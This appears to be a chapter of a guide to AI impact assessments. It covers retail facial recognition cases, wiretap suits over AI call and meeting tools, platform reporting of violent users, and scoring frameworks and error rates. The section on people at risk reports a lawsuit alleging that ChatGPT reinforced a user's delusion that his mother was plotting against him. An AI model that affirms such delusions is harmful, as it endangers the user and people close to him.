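Notifying people is worthwhile even when getting their consent isn't possible. A man wrongly ejected from a shop by a guard can complain about the camera only if he knows there is one. A sign about the camera may also deter some of the people the shop is worried about.

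### The Bunnings case

Bunnings trialled face matching in one store for two months from November 2018, then used it until November 2021 in up to 62 Australian stores that it considered high-risk. The software turned each face into a set of numbers and compared them with a watchlist. Bishop (2026) reports in *To Scan or Not to Scan* that if there was no match, the system deleted the numbers after an average of 4.17 milliseconds.

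In 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that Bunnings had broken Australian privacy law by collecting sensitive information without consent, failing to take reasonable steps to tell people, and lacking proper procedures. The OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool* put the number of people scanned at "likely hundreds of thousands" across 63 stores (later OAIC releases count 62). Kind accepted that the company meant well, but called face matching the most intrusive option available.

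Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the case. It argued that it had not "collected" the faces of people not on the list, because the system only analysed them for an instant before deleting them. The tribunal disagreed on 4 February 2026, because the images had been held in a server's memory and the law sets no minimum time for collection.

However, the company won on consent. Australian law allows an organisation to collect sensitive information without consent in certain situations, and the tribunal held that one applied. Lawyers disagree on which. Klimt, Brown and Suzuki (2026), in *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*, cite the exception for serious threats to life, health or safety, while Bishop cites the one for suspected unlawful activity or serious misconduct. The OAIC's guide treats the problem at Bunnings as both. The difference matters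 to other retailers because, of the two, only the safety exception requires that getting consent be unreasonable or impracticable.

Both exceptions required the company to reasonably believe that the collection was necessary. The tribunal considered whether the cameras worked, whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough, and whether the benefit justified the intrusion. It accepted that alerts let staff deal with known offenders before a theft or confrontation, although known offenders were a fairly small share of all offenders. No other security measure could identify them as they arrived. Staff in a store faced threats or abuse at least every two to three days, the buildings had several entrances, and the shelves held axes and drills. People also checked each match before acting on it.

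The commissioner and the tribunal disagreed mainly about how to weigh two columns of the table. Kind gave great weight to the number of people scanned. The tribunal gave more weight to how little each person lost, since the system deleted their data in milliseconds and nobody could rebuild a face from it. It weighed that small loss against the violence that staff faced. Both approaches are defensible, but the tribunal's depends heavily on the details of the system.

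Alongside its finding in Bunnings' favour, the tribunal made three against the company, on notice, its privacy policy and its procedures. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Facial recognition and privacy* reports that some entrance signs mentioned only video surveillance, while others added that this "may include facial recognition". Shoppers could not tell from "may" whether the cameras were matching faces that day, or why. The privacy policy did not mention the technology. The tribunal expected more from a company of that size, and also criticised it for making "random enquiries and actions" instead of a formal, documented assessment of the privacy risk.

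Kind did not appeal the ruling. The OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* told retailers to treat it as a case study rather than "a green light". Critics were more worried, and Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* warned about the ruling's possible effects on consent and surveillance across the country.

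The regulator's revised guide, published on 29 July 2026, explains how shops should apply the ruling. A shop must take reasonable steps to notify everyone whose face the camera captures, including people whose faces produce no match. At a minimum, it must tell people that face recognition is in use, where and why, if possible before they enter. A general notice about surveillance is not enough. The guide also advises that scanning everyone would be disproportionate for less serious wrongdoing without violence or a repeated pattern, which ought to rule out scanning to catch occasional petty theft. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must also cover computer-assisted decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. Some of this may still change because a separate finding against the retailer Kmart is under review, with hearings due in early 2027, according to the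 OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*.

On 1 December 2026 Bunnings announced that it would bring the cameras back, starting in South Australia in February 2027, then in Victoria from mid-year and in the other states and territories after that. Biometric Update's *Bunnings picks Vix Vizion for Australian facial recognition rollout* reports that two members of the company's retail crime team must confirm a match before anyone acts, and that the system will delete the face data behind each alert after 72 hours. The OAIC said it had played no part in approving the plan.

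The new system differs from the one the tribunal examined. Bunnings now promises to delete non-matches within two seconds. That limit is about 480 times the old average, though a limit and an average are not quite comparable, and two seconds is still very short. The change in scale matters more, because the company had picked the original stores as high-risk, while the new plan covers most of its Australian stores. The guide calls for separate assessments where stores differ in their threats or layout, and a quiet store may not pass even if a store with more violence did.

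The benefit is also limited to incidents involving repeat offenders. Bunnings counted 8,066 threatening, aggressive or violent incidents in 2025–26, and repeat offenders accounted for 28% of threatening or violent incidents over five years. If that share held in 2025–26, they caused about 2,260 incidents, and cameras that recognised every repeat offender would have done nothing about the other 5,800. Even so, the cameras might help a lot of frightened staff. John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia told Information Age that cameras help to investigate crime, not to prevent it. The tribunal's finding on early alerts is evidence against his claim, at least for repeat offenders.

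### When an AI listens to calls and meetings

Voice recording raises the same problem and is harder to notice than a shop camera. In the United States, most lawsuits by people whom AI systems recorded have relied on the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA). One part of it forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and another forbids outsiders to intercept a communication in transit. The federal Wiretap Act is weaker and generally requires only one party's consent. Many of the cases depend on whether the AI vendor is an outsider or just a tool of the company using it, like a tape recorder.

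In Ambriz v. Google, Misael Ambriz alleged that Google's call-centre AI had listened to a call to the phone company Verizon. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the first complaint in its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* but allowed an amended one. On 10 February 2025, the court let the amended complaint proceed. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that Google's ability to use the calls for its own purposes was enough at that stage, whether or not it had done so.

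The case has made little progress. Google moved to dismiss a third amended complaint in June 2026, arguing that the companies using its software had told callers about recording and outside service providers, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). Google filed its reply on 10 September, and the court has not yet ruled.

*The Collapse of Capability Theory* (Aiello, 2025) contrasts Ambriz with a later appeal ruling, Popa v. Microsoft, which held that routine tracking on a website caused no actual harm. The makers of Otter.ai, a program that joins and transcribes online meetings, relied unsuccessfully on Popa when people without Otter accounts sued. On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee distinguished a private talk with a doctor from the tracking of mouse movements on a pet-supply website, which the judge likened to a shop assistant watching customers.

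Otter also argued that its notetaker was an invited participant. Lee rejected this because the plaintiffs alleged that Otter kept the recordings and trained its own models on them, which made it more than the host's tool, according to National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?*. The core wiretap claims and an Illinois voiceprint claim went ahead. The computer-hacking claims failed, as did some privacy claims from people who called their conversations "private" without describing them. National Law Review's *When AI Takes Notes* notes that the ruling does not establish that Otter broke any law. The ruling also does not test the Ambriz theory on its own, because these plaintiffs alleged that Otter actually used the recordings, not just that it was able to.

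AI phone agents are in a similar position. Duane Morris' *California Court Allows Privacy Claims Against AI Voice Assistant* reports that in August 2025 a judge let a suit proceed against ConverseNow, whose agent had taken a customer's pizza order and card details. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a suit filed against SoundHound in July 2026 by a woman who had called the restaurant chain Chipotle. She heard that the call "will be recorded", but alleges that this didn't tell her another company would receive the call and use it to improve its AI. She quotes SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence.

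Another July suit is against Granola, a notetaker that captures sound on the user's own computer, so no visible bot joins the meeting. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) quotes Granola's website as advertising that other people in the room "won't know it's there". The plaintiff never used Granola but was in a meeting with someone who did.

Companies have won some of these cases. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics, which rested only on the federal Wiretap Act. Papa John's and its call-centre contractor won a California case outright this summer. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) advises defendants to check early whether their call centres use any traditional landlines or mobile hardware. A caller's legal protection may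 then depend on equipment she cannot see and that has little to do with whether anyone treated her fairly.

Without waiting for the courts, a deployer can use its greeting to tell callers that an AI is answering, which company runs it, and whether that company keeps the call. The contract can forbid the vendor to train on calls, which also weakens the argument that the vendor is an outsider. For meetings, Saladrigas and colleagues advise getting express consent from all participants before the AI starts, and checking whether default settings expose people who never signed up.

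None of this reaches people who are mentioned in a conversation but take no part in it. If a customer tells a chatbot that her payment is late because her husband is in hospital, she has disclosed his illness, and he won't learn of it from a greeting he never sees. The deployer can protect him only by keeping less information, for example by deleting the transcript once the payment query is closed and leaving his illness out of her customer record.

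### People at risk from a user

A user's messages sometimes suggest that somebody else is in danger. The company running the AI can refuse to help, ban the account or tell the police, and the person in danger usually knows nothing about it.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it sends conversations in which a user appears to be planning to harm others to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers judge that there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may refer the case to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

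In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user's account over violent content. It considered telling the police but decided that the account showed no credible or imminent plan. In February 2026 that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to alert the police. OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for reporting users, who no longer had to reveal a target, a method and a time. It said it would have reported the account under the new criteria. It also disclosed that the user had opened a second account.

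About eight months passed between the ban and the attack. A threshold that requires an "imminent" threat will miss most violence that far off. A looser threshold sends police to the homes of novelists, angry teenagers and people in a mental health crisis, and some of those visits will go badly. People may also stop typing things that a friendly answer could have defused. The right threshold is not obvious, and the public cannot check where OpenAI has set it without knowing how many cases it reports and how many turn out to be real.

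The victim may also be someone close to the user. In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him. If the allegation is true, the danger came partly from the chatbot's own replies, and a company that only checks for users announcing plans would miss that part.

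The company should clearly tell users, before they type anything, that people may read flagged conversations and pass them to the police. A person should read the whole conversation, since one violent sentence may come from a film script, and the company should send the police no more than they need. If it bans the account, it should give the user a reason and a way to object, unless doing so would put someone in danger.

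A possible victim cannot ask the company for help, so the company has to act without a request. Reviewers should write down who could get hurt, even if they can only say "pupils at a school". The company should know in advance which police force to call and who may make the call outside working hours. A ban alone protects nobody, because the user can open another account, as the user in Tumbler Ridge did. If the company decides not to report a user, a named person should sign the reasons and set a date to review the case and check for new accounts.

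A shop also needs a small version of this list. Its refund chatbot will eventually receive a threat from a furious customer who knows which driver delivered the parcel and where he parks. The chatbot's table of affected parties should include the driver, and someone on the evening shift has to know that it is their job to ring and warn him.

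## Writing the impact assessment

The list of affected people goes into the impact assessment, a longer document that also covers how the system affects them and what the deployer will do about it. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), sets out an order for the contents and includes an example template. A deployer can use another order, but this one works well because the early parts supply facts for the later ones. For example, the deployer needs to know what a camera is for and which door it covers before listing its harms.

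Most poor entries would be true of almost any shop, so nobody can show that they are wrong. The entries below are invented examples for the supermarket's cameras.

| Part | Poor entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To improve safety and the customer experience | To tell guards when someone who has assaulted or threatened staff here comes back. Not for petty theft, marketing or watching staff |
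| Data | CCTV images, handled under our privacy policy | The faces of about 7,000 people a week; 300 watchlist photographs, of which 40 are blurred |
| Model | Industry-leading AI, 99% accurate | The vendor's matcher, version 6.2, with the threshold at 0.80. The vendor chose that figure. Nobody has tested it on our cameras |
| Deployment environment | Retail premises | One west-facing entrance, with glare after 4 pm; a primary school 200 metres away; a single guard after 8 pm |
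| Interested parties | Customers and staff | 6,000 adult shoppers a week, 900 children, 60 drivers, 80 staff and 300 people on the watchlist, with what each group could lose |
| Benefits and harms | Safer shops, minimal privacy impact | Staff reported 26 threats last year, 9 of them from people we had already banned. A false match sends someone home without food, in front of neighbours |
| Failures and misuse | Errors may occasionally occur | A guard acts without looking at the photograph. A manager adds a former employee after a quarrel |
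| Measures | Staff will receive appropriate training | A second person checks each match before anyone approaches the shopper. The operations director removes the blurred photographs by 1 March |

ISO/IEC 42005 has separate headings for the system's purpose, intended uses and unintended uses, and all three are worth filling in. If the stated purpose covers only people who have threatened staff, a manager who adds a boy to the system for stealing chocolate is breaking the shop's own rule, and a colleague can point to the written purpose.

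For a refund chatbot, the most important data is the refund policy. The entry should name the page that holds the current version and the person who updates it. Air Canada's website contained two different answers to the same question about bereavement fares, and someone filling in this entry properly might have noticed the discrepancy.

Deployers often struggle with the model entry, because only the vendor knows how it trained and tested the software. "We don't know" is an acceptable answer in a draft if it comes with a date and the name of the person who will ask. Deployers should replace that answer before the document is signed if the system can get someone thrown out of a shop.

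The deployment environment includes places and languages. A chatbot that gives the right refund period in English may give a different one in Portuguese, and a deployer that tests only in English will not find out. The final draft of the ISO/IEC standard includes among interested parties anyone who can "perceive itself to be affected". That covers a man who wrongly believes that the shop's cameras have flagged him, and the shop needs an answer for him.

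The entry on benefits and harms must list who receives each. Cashiers and guards gain most from the cameras, and the shop gains from any fall in theft. The person who loses most from a false match gains almost nothing, and a phrase like "positive overall impact" hides that person's loss.

The draft standard defines foreseeable misuse as use that the developer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". The main concern is therefore intended users, such as a tired guard who trusts his phone or a customer who types her card number into the refund chat, rather than hackers.

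For each harm, the measures section should either give a remedy, with the person responsible and a due date, or state plainly that the deployer accepts the harm. Deployers rarely state that they accept a harm, although most systems have some harm that nobody intends to fix.

An impact assessment for a simple refund chatbot may need only two pages. ISO/IEC's draft allows a shorter first assessment to decide whether a system needs the full one, provided that the organisation writes down what counts as high-risk. Without that definition, the team that wants the system will tend to decide that it is not high-risk.

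### Who signs, and when to start again

The accountable owner knows the system best and should normally write or commission the assessment. The owner should not be its only approver, since few people reject their own projects. Someone more senior should sign it, and that person should have the authority to refuse and a bonus that does not depend on the system. ISO/IEC's draft tells organisations to assign responsibility for the approval process and for escalation, but lets them choose the people.

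It helps if the signer adds a few sentences in their own words about the worst harm they are accepting and why. A signer who can't do this has probably not read the document. If someone who worked on the assessment disagrees with it, the objection should go into the file beside the signature.

Under ISO/IEC's draft, organisations should consider a reassessment when there is a change in the system's intended use, users, data, type, performance, surroundings or locations, or in customers' expectations, the law, contracts, internal policies or interested parties. They should reassess before making the change that calls for it. The list is sensible but so broad that a busy shop would have to reassess its chatbot very often.

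A workable rule is to write a new assessment when a change extends the system to people it did not affect before, or lets it do something new to people. Sharing the watchlist with a second branch meets the first condition. Letting the chatbot refuse refunds, when it previously only explained the policy, meets the second. For other changes, such as a new model version or a lower threshold, the owner can test the system again and revise the relevant entries, though correcting a spelling mistake in the refund policy requires neither step.

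Small changes also add up, so the document needs a review date even if no single change is large enough to trigger one.

### Canada's score

Canadian federal departments must complete a scored Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, dated 28 May 2026, sets out the current scoring. Officials answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. The result, expressed as a percentage, determines which of four impact levels applies.

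The level then determines how much of the decision the software may make. The last two columns below follow the wording proposed in November 2024 in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, so departments should check those columns against the version in force. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's older *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires human decisions starting at Level III.

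| Level | Score | Human involvement | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system may decide alone; people check quality and can override it | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | As Level I | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | A person makes the final decision | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | As Level III | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Suppose a benefits office wants software that picks out suspicious claims and stops the payments. Its officials answer the risk questions as follows:

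| Risk area | Maximum | Office's score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 28 |
| Total | 169 | 92 |

The Secretariat does not specify the denominator for the percentage, but the natural choice is the maximum score of 169. On that reading, the office scores 92 out of 169, or 54%. This is Level III, so a person must decide before any payment stops.

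That assumes a weak mitigation score. The deduction starts at 80% of 77, which is 61.6, so the office needs 62 points. With 61, it stays at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. One more point, perhaps for better privacy paperwork, lowers its risk score to 92 × 0.85 = 78.2, or 46%. That is Level II, where the software may stop payments by itself. The same thing can happen to any system with a raw score between about 87 and 99.

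Some reward for good safeguards is reasonable, since a department that keeps audit trails and checks its data will probably do less damage. But the reward can remove a different safeguard, and it takes effect all at once.

The Secretariat also tells officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it means that not knowing the answer lowers the score. If the benefits office could not answer questions that would have added 8 of its 92 points, it would score 84, or just under 50%, and fall into Level II without improving anything.

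A low impact level can also result from a narrow view of what the system does. Canada's passport service uses facial recognition to compare applicants' photographs with earlier ones. According to the Government of Canada's *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports*, an assessment found little to no effect on clients' rights, health or economic interests because the system doesn't decide whether to issue a document. An officer reviews any application with a problem. That review is a real protection, but by the same reasoning the supermarket's cameras would have little effect on anyone because the guard decides whom to eject, even though he would never have approached the man with the milk without the alert.

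### Who must assess under EU law

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before a deployer first uses certain high-risk systems. The requirement applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, such as healthcare or housing, unless the system is used in critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

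An ordinary supermarket is not on this list, even though its face-matching cameras count as high-risk, because it is a private company that sells groceries. A town council that put the same cameras at its swimming pool would have to do the assessment. Under this article, a bank has to assess its credit scoring but not the software that blocks suspicious payments, because the Act excludes fraud detection from the credit-scoring category.

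Deployers on the list must describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and the specific risks of harm to them. They must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. Deployers must update this information when it changes, and send the results of the assessment to the national market surveillance authority on a template that the EU's AI Office is to supply.

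Article 27 asks for a fuller description than Canada's method, but it produces no score, and no finding in the assessment triggers a requirement for a human decision. Canada's method is cruder but has direct consequences. Under Article 27, the deployer must notify the authority but doesn't have to wait for its approval. In similar cases, the deployer can also rely on an earlier assessment or on the vendor's. A vendor's assessment may describe the model well, but it can't account for local details such as a school near the door where the system is used.

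The duty starts on 2 December 2027, with the other postponed rules for stand-alone systems. Older guides, including Compliance Kit's *FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, still give August 2026. A supermarket that scans faces in the EU almost certainly needs a data protection impact assessment already, because the General Data Protection Regulation requires one for large-scale use of sensitive data. Deployers that must do both assessments can now refer to the data protection assessment in their AI Act assessment.

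### The Foodstuffs assessment

Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (August 2026) is an example from a New Zealand supermarket franchise group with more than 300 stores. It covers the stores that use face matching, and the group wrote it on their behalf after a trial that the country's Privacy Commissioner found lawful.

The system works much like the invented one in this section. Cameras capture everyone who enters, and software from the Australian company Vix Vizion compares each face with that store's watchlist. If there is no match, the system deletes the image and the numerical template made from it within 60 seconds. It raises an alert only for a match of at least 93%. Two trained staff members must then confirm the match before anyone acts. The system deletes the image behind an alert at midnight, but the group keeps a record without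 the image for three years.

Two staff members must also approve each watchlist entry. Entries last up to two years for offenders and three months for people who helped them, and the stores do not share their lists. Staff may not add anyone under 18 or anyone with a disability. The entries are checked every quarter for problems such as poor photographs or too many false alerts.

Much of this is specific enough for an outsider to check. Foodstuffs explains, for instance, that it raised the match setting from 90% to slightly above the 92.5% the Commissioner had recommended. It also describes the signs at the entrances and plans to review the assessment every year, or sooner if the use of the system changes.

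Foodstuffs also lists the alternatives it tried, including extra security, staff training, better store layouts and fog cannons, and two it considered, weapon detection and cameras that track suspicious behaviour. Many deployers would skip this step. Its comparison of the options is weaker, because it rejects each one for failing to identify previous offenders as they arrive, which only face matching does. Foodstuffs could have made a fairer comparison by estimating how many assaults the stores would prevent by spending the same money on guards.

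The purpose is also stated loosely. The "sole purpose" is to prevent and reduce repeated harmful behaviour by previous offenders, but a later passage says that stores need accurate identification of repeat offenders to help them compile evidence for the police. Compiling evidence may be a good reason to have the system, but it is a second purpose.

Foodstuffs North Island's 93% setting is a threshold for how similar the software rates two faces. The company calls it an "accuracy level", but it does not mean that 93% of alerts are correct. Foodstuffs cites NIST's tests of the algorithm as evidence of accuracy, but those tests don't measure how often these stores confront the wrong person.

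The assessment reports an estimated 369 serious incidents avoided, but it does not give the number of misidentifications, people scanned or people on the watchlists. It does describe a process for handling misidentifications, including the option of one led by Māori custom. Without the missing figures, readers cannot weigh the estimated benefit against the harm. The group says it records performance data, so it could presumably publish a count of misidentifications.

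Foodstuffs says that it and its stores "take 100% ownership, accountability and responsibility" for using the technology in a compliant way, but it doesn't name a person or job title responsible for the system. The franchisor, separately run stores, vendor and contracted guards can pass a complaint among themselves for weeks.

The conclusion that the system is proportionate depends on the stores adopting "the privacy recommendations set out in this PIA". The published document does not list those recommendations or the risks they are meant to reduce. The safeguards it describes may be the recommendations in another form, but a reader in August 2027 will not be able to check, one by one, whether the stores have adopted them.

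### What Rite Aid had failed to assess

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows what can happen without an impact assessment. It used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. In a December 2023 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission said the system had produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

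According to the Commission, Rite Aid had not considered the risks of misidentification, including the higher risk for some people because of their race or sex. It had not tested the software's accuracy before use, or asked its vendors whether they had. It had put poor-quality photographs on the watchlist, trained staff inadequately, and failed to track how often alerts were false. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones.

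One watchlist photograph set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. No one person could have visited all those stores in that time, and anyone counting alerts would have noticed the problem by the second day. At Foodstuffs, a single bad photograph could not set off alerts in so many stores, because each store keeps its own watchlist.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations and settled, so no court tested them. The settlement banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years, and required written assessments before it used any similar biometric system after that. Nearly every failure alleged in the complaint fits a heading in ISO/IEC 42005, which was published seventeen months later. Poor photographs come under data, untested accuracy under the model, and the neighbourhoods where the system was used under the deployment environment.

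### Assessments as paperwork

Rite Aid might have filled in all those headings and carried on as before. In *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a Data & Society report, Emanuel Moss and colleagues argue that an assessment does not produce accountability by itself. Whoever writes it decides which effects count as "impacts", and these may not match the harms that people actually suffer. If the deployer chooses the impacts and nobody outside can demand an answer, the assessment may be tidy but cover the wrong effects. The passport assessment comes close to this, since it counts the system's effects as small because an officer makes the decision.

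*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines what Canada's public register of government AI systems omits as well as what it reveals, using a framework that considers staff discretion and office procedures along with the algorithm. Impact assessments can have similar omissions, because a form that describes only the software will not show, for example, that a guard has stopped looking at the photographs.

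Publishing the assessment is the easiest way to answer these criticisms. Canadian departments must publish their final results, and the World Privacy Forum spoke to an immigration lawyer who uses them to understand how the immigration agency's systems affect his clients. Most people have no such lawyer, and many will never know that an assessment exists, but journalists and competitors can also read what is published. Foodstuffs deserves some credit for publishing its assessment, because outsiders could not otherwise have seen the gaps in it.

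Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a system at Level II or III needs at least one outside expert reviewer, and one at Level IV needs at least two. Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, including any payment for the review. They begin by checking the department's answers against the evidence to confirm the impact level. The department then publishes the review or a summary of it. However, the department chooses its reviewers, and Level I systems need no review. A department that understates its risks enough to reach Level I therefore avoids having a reviewer check its answers.

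Consultation can reveal harms that the deployer has not thought of, if it happens before the deployer buys the system. Foodstuffs consulted the Privacy Commissioner and two Māori data consultants, and says that it is still talking to Māori communities and staff. In Canada's scoring, consultation earns at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and a department needs only 62 for the full deduction, so it can earn that deduction with no points for consultation. Whatever the score, the assessment should record what people said and what the deployer changed as a result, or why it changed nothing.

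An impact assessment depends on someone having the power to refuse the system. Under Canada's proposed wording, a Level IV system cannot operate without the Treasury Board's approval. A private deployer has to create that power for itself, for example by letting the signer withhold the budget until the assessment is good enough. It should also keep a list of the systems it has rejected, delayed or changed because of an assessment. If that list is still empty after forty signed assessments, staff will have concluded that the form is a formality and will fill it in with little care.

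## Counting the errors, before launch and in use

An impact assessment has to state how often the system misjudges people, and a deployer can only find that out by counting the errors. Vendors usually give a single accuracy percentage. Even when that figure is correct, a guard may learn very little from it about whether the next alert is right.

### How an accurate camera can be wrong most of the time

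Take the invented supermarket, with its 14,000 visits a week. Suppose people on the watchlist make 10 of those visits, the camera recognises them nine times out of ten, and it wrongly matches one in every 1,000 other visitors. A week then looks like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 9 correct alerts | 1 false negative | 10 |
| Not on the watchlist | 14 false positives | 13,976 correctly left alone | 13,990 |
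| Total | 23 | 13,977 | 14,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all visits that the system got right, 13,985 out of 14,000, or 99.89%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, 9 out of 23, or 39%. Despite the system's high accuracy, a guard who acted on every alert would confront an innocent person about three times in five. The miss rate, the share of watchlist visits that set off no alert, is 1 in 10.

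The gap between accuracy and precision comes from the base rate, the share of all cases that really are what the system is looking for. Here it is 10 in 14,000, or 0.07%. There are so many innocent visitors that even a tiny error rate among them produces more alerts than the few people on the list. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of listed people the camera catches and *f* the share of other visitors it wrongly flags, then

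precision = *bh* ÷ (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If people on the list made 100 visits a week instead of 10, the same camera would have a precision of 87%. Precision measured at a branch they visit often therefore doesn't apply to a branch they rarely visit. It also doesn't apply after a big change in the watchlist, because each added photograph is one more face that an innocent shopper might resemble.

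Unplugging the camera would raise its accuracy to 99.93%, since it would then be right about everyone except the 10 listed visitors.

The choice of denominator matters as much with real systems. College of Policing's *Terminology*, which British police forces use for live facial recognition, defines the false alert rate as false alerts divided by the number of people who walk past the camera. Essex Police had 61 alerts from its early deployments, one of them wrong. Biometric Update reported the overall accuracy as 99.9997%, which implies a denominator of roughly 330,000 faces. As a share of alerts, the same error is 1 in 61, or 1.6%. Both are good results, but the second rate is more relevant to someone the police have just stopped because of an alert. Neither figure includes misses. The force later paused the system over possible accuracy and bias risks, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations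 of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

### What the Foodstuffs trial counted

The most detailed public figures from shops come from the Foodstuffs North Island trial in New Zealand, which ran in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) gives the main counts, from which the rates follow:

| | Number | Rate |
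|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 225,972,004 | |
| Alerts | 1,742 | 7.7 per million scans |
| Alerts confirmed as matches | 1,208 | 69% of alerts |
| Alerts not confirmed | 534 | 31% of alerts, or 2.4 per million scans |

A precision of around 69% is far better than the invented supermarket's, although listed people were even rarer among these scans. Precision was this high because the software so seldom flagged people who weren't listed. If it had wrongly flagged 10 faces per million, it would still have been correct on 99.999% of scans of unlisted people, but some 2,260 false alerts would have outnumbered the 1,208 correct ones, and precision would have dropped to 35%.

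The 69% is approximate. An unconfirmed alert may be a false positive, or it may be a real match that staff could not verify before the person left. During the trial, stores also raised the match level required for staff to step in, according to Buddle Findlay's *Privacy Commissioner Finds Foodstuffs' Use Of Facial Recognition Technology Justified*, so the totals combine results from at least two thresholds. The software's match setting has gone up since the trial, so the 69% may no longer apply to the system in use.

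The scans include repeat scans of the same person, so the alert rate per million scans is lower than the rate per million visits. Each store averaged about 42,000 scans a day. If a store had 3,000 visits a day (an assumption, since no visit count was published), the cameras scanned each visitor about 14 times, and there were 33 unconfirmed alerts per million visits, or one in 30,000. Alerts per visit is the more useful rate for comparing shops, and a door counter is enough to produce it.

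In the trial, the system also deleted 99.999% of faces within a minute, which is roughly the share that set off no alert. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because it would have been about as high if the cameras had missed everyone on the watchlist.

Nobody knows how many offenders the systems missed, because a missed offender triggers no alert and the store may never learn that the person came in. Banks have a slightly better idea of what their fraud software misses, because customers report many of the thefts it fails to block.

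### How many people did staff wrongly approach?

Foodstuffs hired an analytics firm, Scarlatti, to evaluate the trial. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* reports that staff approached the flagged person after about half of the alerts, and that Scarlatti found nine cases in which they approached the wrong person. Staff asked two of the nine to leave. Foodstuffs attributed all nine cases to human failure.

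Mary Sagen, a critic of the trial, quotes the Privacy Commissioner's inquiry report in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties. According to Sagen, the checking process failed in up to 13 cases, in which staff either approached someone without two people verifying the match or found out afterwards that they had the wrong person. Some of those 13 may therefore have been real matches that staff had not checked properly.

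In another 104 cases, the store's notes were too unclear to judge. For 70 of them, the notes did not show whether the person was a match or whether anyone had approached them. For 31, staff had clearly approached the person but had not recorded whether the match was right. The remaining three were unclear about both.

Sagen adds the 104 to the 13 and later calls all 117 "failures". That goes too far, because an incomplete note is not a wrongful approach. But Foodstuffs cannot count the 104 as successes either. If about half of the 1,742 alerts led to an approach, there were about 871 approaches. Nine errors would then be a rate of 1%, or one approach in 97. If every doubtful case had been a wrongful approach, which is very unlikely, the rate would be 13%, or one in seven. Better notes would have taken the stores a minute per alert and removed most of this uncertainty.

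Foodstuffs said that "with 1,742 positive alerts" it was right more than 98% of the time, but did not show how it calculated this. Thirteen failures in 871 approaches would give 98.5%, but only 69% of the alerts were confirmed matches. In an earlier release, carried by Scoop, the company said it had successfully identified "over 1,747" offenders, but that was the number of alerts at the time.

Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* found a similar mistake in those early results. Foodstuffs had reported one misidentification, plus four customers whose identity staff established after speaking to them, but those four were also misidentifications. Counting all five, and dividing by approaches instead of alerts, raises the error rate from one in 1,747 to five in about 875, or one in 175, which is ten times as high.

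Before the cameras arrived, guards relied on memory and also approached the wrong people, so some of the nine might have happened anyway. Sagen quotes Scarlatti's judgement from the inquiry report that facial recognition most likely increased the chance of a false approach simply because staff approached more people.

### What does "99.98% accurate" mean?

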